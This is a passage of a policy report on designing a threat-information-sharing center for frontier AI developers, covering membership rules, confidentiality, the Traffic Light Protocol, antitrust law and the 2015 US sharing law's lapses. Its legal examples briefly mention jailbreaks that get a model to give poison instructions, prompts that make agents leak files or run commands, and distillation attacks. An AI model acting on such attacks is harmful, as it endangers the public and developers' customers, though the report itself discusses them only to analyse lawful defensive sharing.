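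Choosing a funding source also means considering who could cut the budget, and how fast. Members of a fee-funded center leave one at a time, while the federal government stopped ten categories of the MS-ISAC's work on a single day. A long notice period and a reserve would both soften the effect of a cut. FS-ISAC had net assets of $21.3 million at the end of 2024, equal to about five and a half months of spending, though some of that may not be cash. A center with few members depends more on each one. If six frontier developers split a center's costs equally, a single departure would remove a sixth of its income.

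The founder also has to know who can demand the data, and the choice of owner offers the least protection here. FS-ISAC's rules cover the case where a court or an authority orders someone to hand over confidential information. Whoever receives the order must try to warn the center first, if the law permits, so that the center and the affected firms can contest it. NERC's wall restrains its own enforcement staff, but it would not stop a court. Whoever owns the center, no founder can honestly promise that officials will never see a report. But a founder can limit what could be seized by deciding how much the center keeps and for how long.

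## Writing the rules on membership and confidentiality

A bank that reports an intrusion has to trust every firm that reads the report, and it may know hardly any of them. Written rules can replace part of that trust. A founder has to start with the rules on who may join, because members decide how much to reveal based on who will read it.

### Who may join

FS-ISAC limits full membership to regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Companies that sell security products can get a lesser status, without access to the main alert system or the members' chat. American banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets can choose to receive only critical alerts. This option lets the center warn thousands of small institutions without showing them its more sensitive reports.

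Most centers check the firms that apply. FS-ISAC's *Managed Security Services Provider Subscriber Agreement*, a contract for companies that run other firms' security, lets the center verify that the company exists, that its address is correct, that the person applying works there and can sign for it, and that a trade association or regulator recognises it. IT-ISAC, the information-technology center, uses the application form in its *Membership Agreement* to ask why a company wants to join and what it does to show its commitment to security. Companies with headquarters abroad must also state whether they are publicly traded and whether their home country is under American sanctions. These checks should catch impostors, but they reveal little about whether a firm's employees can keep a secret.

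Some centers therefore vet individuals too. Under its 2025 *Membership Guide*, REN-ISAC, the center for universities and research bodies, admits institutions as members but requires a senior officer at each one to nominate each person who will take part. Existing members then have at least six business days to object, and REN-ISAC encourages them to do so privately. REN-ISAC would probably turn away an outside expert whose job is to report incidents publicly. The Swiss national ISAC goes further and has every member pass a government background check, according to Mermoud and colleagues. REN-ISAC considers background checks costly and relies on personal knowledge instead.

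### The member agreement

Drawing on a survey with 25 responses, Huang, Pearlson and Madnick (2017) concluded in *Trust and Collaboration to Enhance Cybersecurity* that a sharing organisation needs an agreement that sets out the relationship, partly to help establish trust. The sample is tiny, but every center discussed here has such an agreement. The agreements differ in ways that are easy to miss.

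Centers differ in how they treat an unmarked report. FS-ISAC treats it as confidential, while IT-ISAC treats it as non-confidential. An IT-ISAC member who reveals something confidential aloud must confirm it in a marked document within ten business days or lose the protection. CI-ISAC (2026), an Australian center for all kinds of critical infrastructure, presumes that anything a member learns through it is confidential unless the member can prove otherwise. Confidentiality is the safer default because a person filing a report during an attack may well forget to mark it.

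Agreements also differ in how long the duty of confidentiality lasts. A firm that leaves FS-ISAC remains bound by the restrictions on the sensitive reports it received. IT-ISAC's members must protect a confidential report for two years after receiving it. That is long enough for a hostile internet address, which attackers soon abandon, but it may be too short for a description of how a firm built its network. CI-ISAC avoids part of the problem by telling members not to share certain material at all, such as legally privileged information, proprietary information and detailed system architecture. A member that accidentally receives such material from another member must destroy it and quietly tell the owner.

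A firm's promise of confidentiality means little unless it covers the firm's staff. FS-ISAC's *Mutual Non-Disclosure Confidentiality Agreement* allows each party to give confidential information only to people who need it and have accepted a written duty of confidentiality. The party is responsible for any breach those people commit.

### Limits on use

A member firm can use a report to harm a rival without passing it to anyone. Suppose a bank's sales staff read an alert, guess which competitor the hackers broke into, and start calling that competitor's business customers. A rule against onward sharing would not cover these calls, because the report never left the bank.

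CI-ISAC addresses this directly by letting members use what they learn only to protect information systems and barring them from taking any competitive advantage from it. FS-ISAC's contract for security providers keeps its information away from people who work on marketing, business development or public policy, and from regulators' examiners. IT-ISAC's rules are much looser and, on their face, would permit the sales calls. Its members may use confidential information for any lawful purpose that the markings allow, although they may not repackage it as a new commercial service.

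A rule about purpose is hard to enforce, because the salesperson can always claim to have picked the customer for another reason. A rule that keeps alerts out of the sales department's accounts is easier to check, and FS-ISAC can audit its security providers once a year to see whether they comply. A founder should probably write both kinds of rule and rely mostly on the second.

### Leaving the name off

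At IT-ISAC a report is anonymous unless the member marks it as attributable. The member has to make reasonable efforts to remove identifying detail, and the center's staff have to check again. FS-ISAC names the source of an alert only if the source explicitly agrees.

Interviews with security chiefs at small firms suggest that anonymity matters to them. In *SMEs' Confidentiality Concerns for Security Information Sharing* (2020), all of them believed that anonymity would reduce the risks of sharing, and one did not care how others used the data as long as it was anonymous. They would not share anything that exposed details of their organisation. However, they were discussing a software tool and had not been asked to share information with competitors.

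Some incidents are so distinctive that readers would recognise the victim without a name. IT-ISAC has a category for these, "Trending & Analysis Only". Its analysts can count such a report in their work on trends, but members never see the raw report. This protects the source well in a large center, but in a very small one even a total can reveal which member it came from.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

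Centers use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of color labels, to tell recipients how widely they may share a report. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the protocol. The current version, 2.0, has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. The list of permitted recipients below follows FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, and the examples are invented.

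| Label | Who may have the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **TLP:RED** | Only the individuals who receive it, such as the people present at a meeting | On a call, a bank admits that hackers are still inside its payment system |
| **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know | An unrepaired flaw in software that many members use |
| **TLP:AMBER** | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it to protect themselves | Addresses that hackers used in a recent intrusion |
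| **TLP:GREEN** | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A description of a new type of fake invoice |
| **TLP:CLEAR** | Anyone, subject to copyright | Advice to the public on recognising the fake invoices |

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must get the source's explicit permission. The source can also add its own restrictions.

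INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates version 2.0 of the protocol to August 2022. That version replaced TLP:WHITE with TLP:CLEAR and added TLP:AMBER+STRICT (CISA, 2022). CI-ISAC's rules of January 2026 still call the lowest label TLP:WHITE, as do FS-ISAC's.

The centers have also changed what the colors mean. FIRST lets a recipient pass TLP:AMBER information to clients, while FS-ISAC lets its members pass it to service providers under contract but not to clients. A bank that gets the same amber warning from two centers may be free to forward one copy to its business customers but not the other. FIRST's definition of "organization" is also ambiguous, because it can be as broad as all the members of a sharing body. A founder should define that word in the center's rules, or two members may read TLP:AMBER+STRICT differently.

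The protocol covers only who may see something. FIRST did not design it to govern licensing, storage or encryption, and it has no effect on freedom-of-information laws. It also doesn't restrict what recipients do with the information, so the sales calls would comply with every label. Above all, the protocol "is not legally binding", unlike formal classification, as CISA notes in a 2022 alert republished by Vulners. A firm that ignores a label has only broken a custom, unless it has signed a contract that requires it to follow the labels.

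### One report from start to finish

Suppose a regional bank finds that a fake invoice has infected its payroll computers, which have been sending data to an unfamiliar internet address. At this point the bank's staff, any investigators it has hired and the hackers know who the victim is.

A bank's security analyst writes a report, leaves out the bank's name, marks it TLP:AMBER and submits it to FS-ISAC. The center's software validates the sender, so the center can still identify the bank. FS-ISAC offers more protection in its separate forum for central banks and regulators. There the system confirms that an authorised subscriber sent the report, but FS-ISAC promises that nobody will know which one. It can keep that promise only if the system stores no record linking the login to the report.

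Next, software pulls the indicators out of the report, and one of the center's analysts reads the rest for clues to which bank sent it. The fake invoice may carry an employee's name, or the infected file may contain the bank's initials. The analyst still knows the source. CI-ISAC makes reports anonymous before they reach its intelligence office, which should reduce the number of staff who know the source.

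The analyst then checks the address against commercial databases and earlier reports. A database company may notice that someone is interested in the address, but the query comes from the center and doesn't identify the bank. If thousands of innocent websites share the server at that address, members that blocked it would cut off legitimate traffic. The British government's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Information Sharing Guide* reserves the word "intelligence" for information that has been vetted and analyzed in this way.

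The analyst keeps the amber label, because only the bank can approve wider sharing, and sends the alert without attribution to the groups of members that need it. Officially, only the center and the bank know the source. But a competitor may have heard that the bank paid its staff late that week, and could guess the source from that. The hackers are a greater danger, because if they used the address against only one victim and a copy of the alert reaches them, they will know who reported them.

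Finally, the other members search their systems for the address. If three of them find it and report back, the center can issue an update based on four victims, which makes the first harder to identify. A member with questions may want to talk to the bank directly. In the Swiss ISAC, members use an internal message board to comment on a report, then exchange the details only in person. By then the source has chosen to reveal itself to at least one colleague.

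### Sending alerts to machines

Many members don't want to copy addresses out of an email. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is an open standard for describing threats in a form that software can read. A STIX record might give an address, the date someone saw it and the malicious program that contacted it. TAXII, a companion standard, defines how one computer requests and receives such records from another. With both, a member's firewall can start blocking an address without anyone retyping it.

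Automated sharing can compromise confidentiality because a STIX record can include a field naming its creator. The center has to empty that field or put its own name there. FIRST lets the designers of each automated system decide how the color labels should work in it.

Some firms can't use the data feeds. In a survey reported by Huang and colleagues, respondents named a lack of money or staff to process such feeds as the greatest organisational obstacle to joining a sharing body or staying in one. Practitioners also complained to Sedenberg and Dempsey about the technical work needed to connect to the federal government's automated program. A center that sends everything by automated feed will mostly serve its larger members.

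### Penalties for a leak

The usual penalty for breaking confidentiality rules is expulsion. FS-ISAC's *End User License Agreement* requires members to handle information under the Traffic Light Protocol, which turns the convention into a contractual duty. A firm that violates it can lose access immediately and forfeit its fees.

Money plays a fairly small part in enforcing these rules. IT-ISAC caps what either side owes the other for a breach of confidentiality at twice the member's dues for the previous year, and excludes lost profits. Its undated form lists dues of $3,000 to $25,000, so the cap would be between $6,000 and $50,000. A leak that drove away a large company's customers could cost it far more. FS-ISAC requires security providers to carry at least $1 million of insurance against unauthorised disclosure. CI-ISAC's rules do not allow a member to sue for contractual damages, but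 its schedule on confidentiality provides for recovering losses, so a member would need to clarify which provision prevails.

CI-ISAC relies more on reputation. A member can complain about another within six months of a breach, and a mediator proposes a remedy. If a party appeals, an arbitrator can make the offender admit the breach publicly and can recommend expulsion. The center then publishes the decision to all members, and the decision binds later cases. The complaining member pays for the mediator, which may deter victims from complaining.

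FS-ISAC, by contrast, sends disputes to arbitration, and nobody involved may reveal that a case even took place without both sides' written consent, unless the law requires it. This spares the victim further exposure, but it also keeps other members from learning who leaked. CI-ISAC's openness is probably the better deterrent. A center could get most of the benefit of both approaches by publishing its decisions without the victim's name.

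A leak can also be an accident. If hackers break into a CI-ISAC member's systems and may have read the center's reports, the member has to investigate and tell the center within 30 days. The center then warns anyone whose sensitive information was exposed, without naming the member that lost it. A month gives the hackers a long head start, but a member that expected immediate expulsion might never report the breach.

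### How trust forms

Rules work better among people who already know each other. Sedenberg and Dempsey's interviewees credited FS-ISAC's early success partly to geography, because so much of American finance was in New York and the banks' security staff knew each other personally. The banks competed for customers, but each also needed the others "on the other ends of the trades".

Sedenberg and Dempsey argue that the sender must trust that nobody will use the report against it, and the recipient must trust that the report is accurate. They add that members must expect roughly equal contributions from each other, which limits free riding. The Swiss survey supports the point about accuracy, since members who considered their colleagues' security knowledge reliable and useful shared their own more often. But the questions behind this finding measured confidence in colleagues' competence rather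 than in their discretion.

Staff turnover threatens trust between individuals. If a bank's security chief leaves, the bank remains a member, but the other members don't know the successor. Some small, secretive groups of security professionals solve this by making the individual the member, so that people keep their place when they change jobs. However, someone can then take one firm's confidences to its competitor. REN-ISAC compromises by leaving membership with the institution but letting people carry over the time they have served toward joining its most trusted group. To do so, they must have left their old job in good standing and moved to another member institution within six weeks. An institution that suspends someone must tell REN-ISAC at once, and REN-ISAC keeps a 24-hour telephone line for emergencies.

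Some evidence suggests that newcomers don't need years to settle in. Mermoud and colleagues found no link between how long people had belonged to the Swiss ISAC and how much they shared. But those newcomers had all passed the background check, which may have given members some of the trust that elsewhere comes from knowing each other.

Sedenberg and Dempsey found that members of larger groups clearly share less, and less sensitive, information. One interviewee blamed "more fingers in the pie", since people in a large group no longer know who is reading. *When Do People Trust Their Social Groups?* (2019), a large survey of ordinary social groups, reports that the role of a group's membership policy changed at around 150 members, roughly the number of relationships a person is thought able to keep up. It also associated higher trust with a lower chance that the group would grow. The survey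 did not study competing firms, so 150 is at best a rough guide.

### Small circles inside a large membership

Trust and confidentiality are harder to maintain in a larger group. Eight firms form only 28 pairs, so their security chiefs can all get to know each other, but 7,000 firms form more than 24 million. Suppose each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a given report, independently of the others. In a group of eight, the chance that at least one of the seven recipients leaks it is 0.7%. That chance rises to 46% with 620 members and 99.9% with 7,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but any fixed risk per recipient gives the same pattern.

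A large membership is still worth having, because each additional firm can block the address named in an alert and may be the first to see the next attack. Members in the survey reported by Huang and colleagues rated a broad membership as the most important feature of a sharing organisation, ahead of a focus on their own industry.

REN-ISAC calls wide reach and strong trust "difficult bedfellows", so it runs a smaller group, XSec, inside its main membership. Most participants receive information that is TLP:AMBER by default, while the default in XSec is TLP:RED. To join XSec, a person must have spent at least six weeks in the security operations group and have vouches from two existing XSec members, at least one of them from another institution. Each vouch must be based on first-hand experience, not on a mutual friend's recommendation, and must say how long the two have known each other and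 explicitly state that the member personally trusts the candidate. The candidate's institution must also be able to deal with infected machines promptly, so that the most sensitive reports go to people who can act on them.

An inner circle may keep the best information to itself. The eight large American banks that reportedly formed their own group probably see attacks that smaller banks would want to know about. A founder can reduce this risk by splitting each report. The account of how the hackers got in stays in the circle, while the addresses they used go to everyone, without the victim's name, as soon as the victim agrees it is safe. Vouching also favours people who already have friends in the field. REN-ISAC acknowledges that vouching does not work for institutions whose staff nobody knows, so a center needs another way to admit them.

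A center for six frontier developers would be small enough for their security chiefs to meet in one room. Leaving names off reports would protect the members very little, so the founders would have to put most of their effort into the limits on how members use shared information and the penalties for breaking them.

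## Making the exchange lawful: antitrust, liability and disclosure

If the security chiefs of six frontier AI developers met privately every month, the meetings would raise antitrust questions in the United States because the companies are competitors. A company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the damage it caused. Firms also fear liability and public-records requests. Congress addressed most of these concerns in 2015, but only for information about cyberattacks. Those protections are temporary, and Congress has moved their expiry date three times.

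### When talk between competitors breaks the law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can violate it by exchanging information, even if they never agree on a price. *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969) involved 18 makers of cardboard boxes that together shipped about 90% of the boxes from plants in the Southeast. On request, each would tell a rival the latest price it had quoted to a particular customer. The companies had not agreed to match prices, but the Supreme Court found that the exchange had kept prices from falling and ruled it illegal.

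Most exchanges of information between rivals aren't automatically illegal. Courts usually weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against oil companies that had shared salary data. The court considered how recent and specific the data were and whether the public could see them. The riskiest exchange is therefore a few firms with similar products privately telling each other their current prices, planned output or next product. A list of hostile internet addresses is also recent and specific, but it contains no information about prices, output or products.

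The Justice Department accepted this distinction early. A company can describe a plan to the department and ask whether it would sue. In October 2000 the department answered such a request from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for power companies. EPRI wanted energy companies to exchange good practice and warnings about weaknesses in their physical and computer security. It promised to keep prices, purchasing and plans for future products out of the exchange, and not to recommend particular manufacturers' products. Vendors could not use the program to negotiate with participants. The department said it did not intend to challenge the program, and that cheaper security might even help competition if consumers got some of the savings.

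A letter of this kind applies only to the plan described in it and doesn't prevent a private lawsuit, so many companies remained nervous. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, issued general guidance in a joint policy statement. They wrote that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. They still intended to judge each exchange on its facts.

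### The safety zone and its withdrawal

Some centers want to pool data that are closer to the forbidden kind, such as what each member spends on security. For many years, they could borrow a rule of thumb from health care. In policy statements from the 1990s, the two agencies described a "safety zone" for hospitals and doctors that took part in surveys of prices and wages. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge a survey that met these conditions:

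- A third party, such as a trade association or a university, ran the survey.
- The data that contributors supplied were more than three months old.
- At least five contributors stood behind each published statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it by weight.
- Readers could not work out any one contributor's figures from the result.

Firms far outside health care designed their surveys to fit these numbers. Suppose six developers report last year's spending on security to a neutral body, which publishes only the total. The survey passes if they all spend the same amount, since each then accounts for 16.7% of the total, but it fails if one accounts for 40%, however carefully the body hides the names. An industry with one or two dominant firms could therefore rarely use the safety zone.

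The Justice Department withdrew the health care statements in February 2023 because it considered them too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, a senior department official, pointed out that modern software can draw useful conclusions from old or aggregated data, which undermines the assumption behind the three-month rule. The agencies did not replace the old numbers. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had supplied much of the reasoning for the 2014 cybersecurity statement. Neither withdrawal covered the 2014 statement.

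Since then, the best clues to the agencies' views have come from lawsuits. In September 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected data from meat processors and sold them detailed reports on each other, alleging that the reports helped the processors raise prices. Agri Stats was a third party, so using one evidently does not rule out a suit. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under the proposal, RealPage could train its models on private lease data only if the data were at least 12 months old, four times the age that the safety zone had required. The terms bind only RealPage, and rents are among the most sensitive kinds of data. A founder could still treat the safety zone's numbers as a minimum, but they no longer provide legal protection.

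### What the 2015 sharing law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies a firmer legal basis for sharing than a policy statement does. It allows any organisation outside the federal government to share a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure with any other such organisation, or with the government, for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". An ISAC counts as such an organisation, so the law covers both a member's report to the center and the center's alert to the other members.

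What a company can share depends on the legal definition of an indicator, which is wider than the everyday one. LegalFix's *§ 1501. Definitions* includes information necessary to describe or identify malicious reconnaissance, ways of defeating a security control, weaknesses in a system, the harm an incident caused and most other attributes of a cybersecurity threat. A company can therefore share much more than addresses and file signatures, but the information has to concern a threat or a weakness in a computer system. The U.S. Code (2020) defines a threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its data.

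For such information, the antitrust exemption is broad. Two or more private firms do not violate any antitrust law by exchanging indicators or defensive measures, or by helping each other prevent, investigate or repair an attack. A bank could, for example, lend its investigators to a rival. The exemption does not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets, as PolicyRisk's summary of the law notes. The clause that rules these out also excludes boycotts and exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or "future competitive planning". If firms on a monthly call about intrusions start discussing the date of their next product launch, the exemption does not cover that discussion.

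The mention of boycotts matters for the rules on expulsion. The law does not entitle a firm that shares information to receive similar information in return, so a center can cut off a free rider without violating any right the law grants. A center that shut out a competitor in order to weaken it would take a much bigger legal risk.

The liability shield ends lawsuits early. Under the U.S. Code, a court must promptly dismiss a case against a private firm for monitoring its own systems in line with the law. A parallel clause protects sharing and receiving indicators. The shield does not protect a firm from lawsuits over the breach itself. If a bank loses its customers' data because it ignored a known flaw, the customers can still sue over the loss, and the shield covers only the bank's decision to warn other banks.

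A firm that shares with the government generally gets the liability shield only if it uses the channel that the Department of Homeland Security runs. Follow-up conversations and companies' communications with their own regulators are exceptions. A bank that emails an indicator to a friend at the FBI may not get the shield, although the law leaves it free to report a crime. The official channel also has to pass indicators automatically to the other designated departments, including Defense and Justice, which may worry anyone who was put off by Snowden's disclosures.

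The U.S. Code exempts indicators held by the government from the Freedom of Information Act and state public-records laws, and gives officials no discretion to release them to the public. The state exemption is especially important to a group like the MS-ISAC, whose members are all public bodies with their own open-records laws. Officials may use what they receive only for listed purposes, which include computer security, preventing deaths or serious economic harm, protecting children, and prosecuting fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

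Regulators may not use an indicator to take action against a company's lawful activities, but they may use it when writing new cybersecurity rules. The word "lawful" leaves some doubt about whether this protection covers a utility whose report reveals that it broke a rule. NERC's internal wall exists to handle that situation.

In return, before sharing an indicator, the sender must remove any information that it knows at the time to be personal and that is not directly related to the threat. It can check for this information itself or use software that does so. A report on a fake invoice might keep the address it came from, because other firms need to block that address, but it should leave out the name of the clerk who opened it. Firms must also protect the indicators they hold with some kind of security control.

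Anyone who receives an indicator under the law must obey lawful restrictions that the sender placed on it, which may give some legal force to a Traffic Light Protocol label that a company attaches to the indicator. Under the law, sharing information also doesn't waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection, but only when a firm gives that information to the federal government. This provision doesn't cover a firm that sends its lawyers' account of a breach to an ISAC, so firms should leave such accounts out of what they share there.

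### Three AI examples

Suppose hackers steal an engineer's password, log in to a frontier developer's computers and try to copy the files that contain its best model. This is clearly a cybersecurity threat, because it is an unauthorised effort to harm the confidentiality of data. The developer can tell its rivals which addresses the hackers used, how they got past the login checks and what kind of file they looked for. The antitrust exemption and the liability shield both apply. The developer should remove the engineer's name, and it should not mention what the model can do or when it will go on sale, because rivals don't need that information to stop the hackers.

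Suppose a user finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, and uses it to get instructions for making a poison. The developer wants to warn its competitors because the same prompt may work on their models. It is unclear whether the law covers this warning. A lawyer could argue that the model's training to refuse is a security control and that the prompt defeats it. But the law defines a security control as something that protects a computer system or its data, and the refusal is there to protect the public. The user also had permission to use the model, and did not damage it or read anyone else's files.

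The law also excludes any action that only violates a consumer's terms of service. That probably rules out a jailbreak typed into an ordinary consumer chatbot account. A business customer has a commercial contract, so the exclusion may not apply, but the jailbreak would still have to meet the main definition. The law is more likely to cover a prompt that makes an AI agent reveal another customer's files or run commands on a company's network. A developer that wants protection should therefore describe any effect the jailbreak had on a system.

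Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, made a similar point in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He said he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover a lot of what AI needs, but he would still like Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a copy. These attacks raise the same problem as the jailbreak, because the attacker may have a valid account and take only the model's answers.

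Sharing a jailbreak isn't illegal just because the law doesn't cover it. Ordinary antitrust law would apply, and the exchange would be much like EPRI's program because it is technical, concerns safety, and can leave out prices and plans. The developer's lawyers would probably approve, but the developer would have no antitrust exemption, and no liability shield if a customer objected to it sharing a record of the conversation.

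Finally, suppose that a center asks each developer when its models will be able to run a large cyberattack without help, and pools the answers into a forecast. The answers are not indicators, because no attack has occurred. They are close to what EPRI promised to keep out, since a developer that says it expects to reach some capability by June reveals part of its product plan. The clause on future competitive planning also weighs against sharing them. The old safety zone would not have covered them either, because it applied to data more than three months old, not predictions.

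Such a forecast can still be lawful under the rule of reason. A court would weigh the public benefit against the chance that developers would use the answers to slow down together, hold back a product or raise prices. The center could lower that chance by collecting the answers itself and never showing one developer another's. But the 2015 sharing law doesn't cover the forecast, so a center that does modelling as well as issuing warnings would work under two sets of rules.

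### Two lapses and three short extensions

Congress set the law to expire after ten years and did not renew it in time, during a fight over government funding. Its status since then has depended on a series of spending bills.

| Period | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force | The original law |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed | None |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | Public Law 119-37 |
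| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed | None |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force | Public Law 119-75 |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force | Public Law 119-103 |

The first extension is a single sentence in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), which ended a government shutdown. The second, on 3 February 2026, replaced the original expiry date with 30 September 2026. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported on 1 September that a new funding package would extend the date a third time, to 11 December. The president approved the package the next day, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

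Sharing remains legal during a lapse, but companies can no longer rely on the law's protections, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* explained. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, listed the lost protections: the liability shield, the antitrust exemption, the limits on public disclosure and the restrictions on regulators. The 2014 policy statement partly replaces the antitrust exemption, but nothing replaces the liability shield. Older laws still protect some information that companies voluntarily give the government about critical infrastructure.

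Information that companies shared before an expiry stays protected afterwards, according to the copy of the clause in Lexaris' *§ 1510*. It is less clear whether the law protects a report that a company sent during a lapse, such as in October 2025. Public Law 119-37 treats the period it covers as having started on 1 October 2025, and one of its other extensions is explicitly not retroactive, which suggests that the extension of the sharing law was retroactive. The February act then changed the end date in the law itself, which now describes one unbroken period from 2015. The law firm Wiley Rein concluded in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* that Congress had renewed the law retroactively from its original expiry.

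This reading seems right, but it was little help to a company lawyer in October 2025 who had to decide whether to approve a report without knowing what Congress would do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) likewise complains that the short renewals leave companies unable to plan for the long term.

There is little sign that sharing collapsed. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more. He is well placed to know, but his alliance's members are security companies that are required to contribute, so they would probably be among the last to stop. A bank with a cautious legal department might stop sooner. The government's automated program might also survive a permanent lapse, at least technically,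 because the Department of Homeland Security was building it under other powers before 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*.

To prepare for the next lapse in the law, a center should state the duties of confidentiality in full in its member agreement instead of relying on the law for them. Members' lawyers should decide in advance which reports they would still approve without the law's protection, so that they don't have to work it out during an attack.

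### The dispute in the Senate

Few members of Congress oppose the law itself, and Roll Call describes support from both parties in both chambers. In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, that would renew the law through 2035 with some changes. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, has two bills that would extend it through fiscal year 2035. One makes no other changes, while the other, introduced during the 2025 shutdown, would also have explicitly made the protections retroactive.

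The obstacle is the Senate committee's chairman, Rand Paul. He wants the renewal to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, for example by "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters". He is mostly angry at CISA, the agency, which tried during the Biden administration to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters accuses him of confusing the agency with the law, which many people call "CISA 2015". Paul may also have chosen this bill because its wide support makes it a good place to attach an amendment.

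Business groups tried again in November 2026, asking Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law into the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The coalition had 35 industry groups (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The Trump administration has also repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal.

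On 8 December, three days before the cyber information-sharing law was due to expire, the House introduced another stopgap bill. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the bill would fund the government through 19 March 2027 and extend the law again. At that point, neither chamber had passed the bill.

A longer renewal looks more likely in 2027. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so Paul will lose the chair. Matishak expects it to go to Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored Peters's plain ten-year extension. But the committee would then have to choose between renewing the law quickly as it stands and reopening its definitions to cover AI. Daniel favours a medium-term renewal of the current text, to give lawmakers time to revise the definitions properly. Renewing first seems sensible, because a debate about whether a jailbreak is an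 attack could take a long time, and banks would be waiting for the result.

### Meetings with officials

The 2015 sharing law covers indicators and defensive measures, but companies and officials also meet to discuss broader matters, such as which threats the government should worry about or how a sector should respond to a crisis. Those meetings can fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires a group that the government sets up or uses for collective advice to announce its meetings, hold them in public and make its records available. A utility executive would be unlikely to describe the grid's weak points under those conditions.

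The Department of Homeland Security solved this in 2006 by creating the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and exempting it from the open-meetings rules, as the Homeland Security Act lets the secretary do for advisory committees. Each sector's coordinating council, such as the one Johnson called finance's "policy arm", could then meet officials in private and give them joint advice. The department ended CIPAC on 7 March 2025.

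After CIPAC ended, a council of companies that met officials to agree on advice risked having to do so in public. Some lawyers would tell their clients to stay away from such meetings until the legal position was clear. A single company could still talk to an official privately, and the members of an ISAC could still warn each other, because neither is a committee advising the government. Companies lost no antitrust exemption or liability shield, because CIPAC had never given them one.

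CIPAC's successor, ANCHOR-CI, can offer the same protection only to the extent that the secretary has exempted it, so a company should check the exemption before its staff speak freely at a meeting. CIPAC's end also shows that the secretary alone can remove the exemption, without a vote in Congress, whereas the sharing law has a public expiry date.

The practical answer for an ISAC is to keep the two kinds of conversation separate. Members can exchange warnings inside the center under the sharing law. When officials want the industry's collective opinion, members can give it in public or through a body that has the exemption.

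### When reporting is compulsory

Voluntary sharing now exists alongside a legal duty to report. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies in critical sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty takes effect through a detailed rule, which CISA proposed in April 2024. The agency estimated that the rule would cover more than 316,000 organisations, but it missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version.

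CIRCIA and the sharing law use the same basic terms, which U.S. Code notes show CIRCIA originally borrowed from the sharing law. Congress has since moved those definitions to a permanent part of the code, so they stay in force when the sharing law lapses. Reports that companies file under CIRCIA are exempt from public-records laws, filing one does not waive privilege, and nobody can sue a company for having filed. These protections also cover reports that companies send CISA voluntarily under CIRCIA, but not a warning that a bank sends to FS-ISAC.

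An ISAC wants reports within minutes, while the hostile address is still in use, and it wants them for failed attacks too. CISA will get a fuller account, but only of serious incidents and up to three days later. Telling an ISAC does not by itself satisfy the duty to report to CISA, but CIRCIA lets a company file through a third party and names ISAOs as an option. A center could therefore offer to turn a member's warning into the official report, so the member would not have to write everything twice.

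A member that sees the ISAC as the place that prepares its legal filings may also start sending every report through its lawyers first. The lawyers would remove details and cause delays, and in the Swiss survey such delays were associated with less sharing. The center would do better to use separate staff and a separate form for the official filing, and to send the quick warning before it.

It is hard to predict whether compulsory reporting will increase voluntary sharing or reduce it. A bank that must tell CISA about a breach has less hope of keeping it entirely secret, so it may be more willing to warn its peers. But the same few people usually write both the report to CISA and the warning to peers, and they will put the one with a legal deadline first. The government seems to think that fear of legal consequences still keeps companies from disclosing attacks. EconoTimes reports that on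 12 November 2026 a federal task force on AI discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks without that fear, as well as incident-reporting standards for AI developers. The task force had not adopted any new protection, and the sharing law was due to expire in 29 days.

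## Analysing pooled data: lessons from finance, aviation and nuclear power

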